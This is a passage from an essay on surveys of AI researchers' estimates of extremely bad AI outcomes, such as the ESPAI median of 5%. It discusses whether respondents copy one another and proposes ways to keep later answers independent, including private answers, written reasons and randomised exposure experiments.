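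Two facts count against widespread copying. The 2016 respondents gave a median of 5% before any ESPAI results existed. And in 2023, people who had hardly thought about the subject, and so were least likely to have read about earlier surveys, also gave 5%. The one exception to the steady record is a separate 2019 survey, which Grace and colleagues mention, in which 524 researchers from two leading machine-learning conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a median chance of only 2%.

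The latest published ESPAI answers date from October 2023, so none of this covers the 2025 statement or the arguments of September 2026. Far more researchers have now seen their colleagues' estimates, so the next survey will be harder to interpret.

### Keeping later answers independent

Organisers can protect some independence by collecting each person's answer privately before showing them anyone else's. ESPAI respondents answer alone, but their invitations have linked to earlier surveys. Grace notes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence, so the links probably had little effect, though leaving them out would still be safer.

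Keeping answers private doesn't make them independent if respondents read the published median last year. Organisers could therefore ask for one estimate based only on the arguments and evidence respondents have examined themselves, and another that takes colleagues' views into account. The first is better suited to pooling, and the second is a better record of what the field believes. Many people would find the two hard to separate, but even a rough attempt would show how much respondents rely on one another.

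Written reasons serve the same purpose. If 300 respondents rely on the same essay, an analyst should count them as little more than one source. A respondent who writes only that Geoffrey Hinton is worried adds nothing to Hinton's own answer. Reasons take time to write, so organisers might ask only a few hundred randomly chosen people for them and pay those people more.

Organisers could also ask respondents whether they have seen earlier results, signed a statement or changed their estimate because of a colleague. People don't always know what influenced them, so an experiment would help check their answers. If a random half of respondents saw the previous survey's median estimate just before answering, the difference between the two halves would show how much seeing a published figure changes people's estimates.

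Organisers of signed statements could adopt the survey practice of inviting a defined group, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, and reporting how many signed, refused or never replied.
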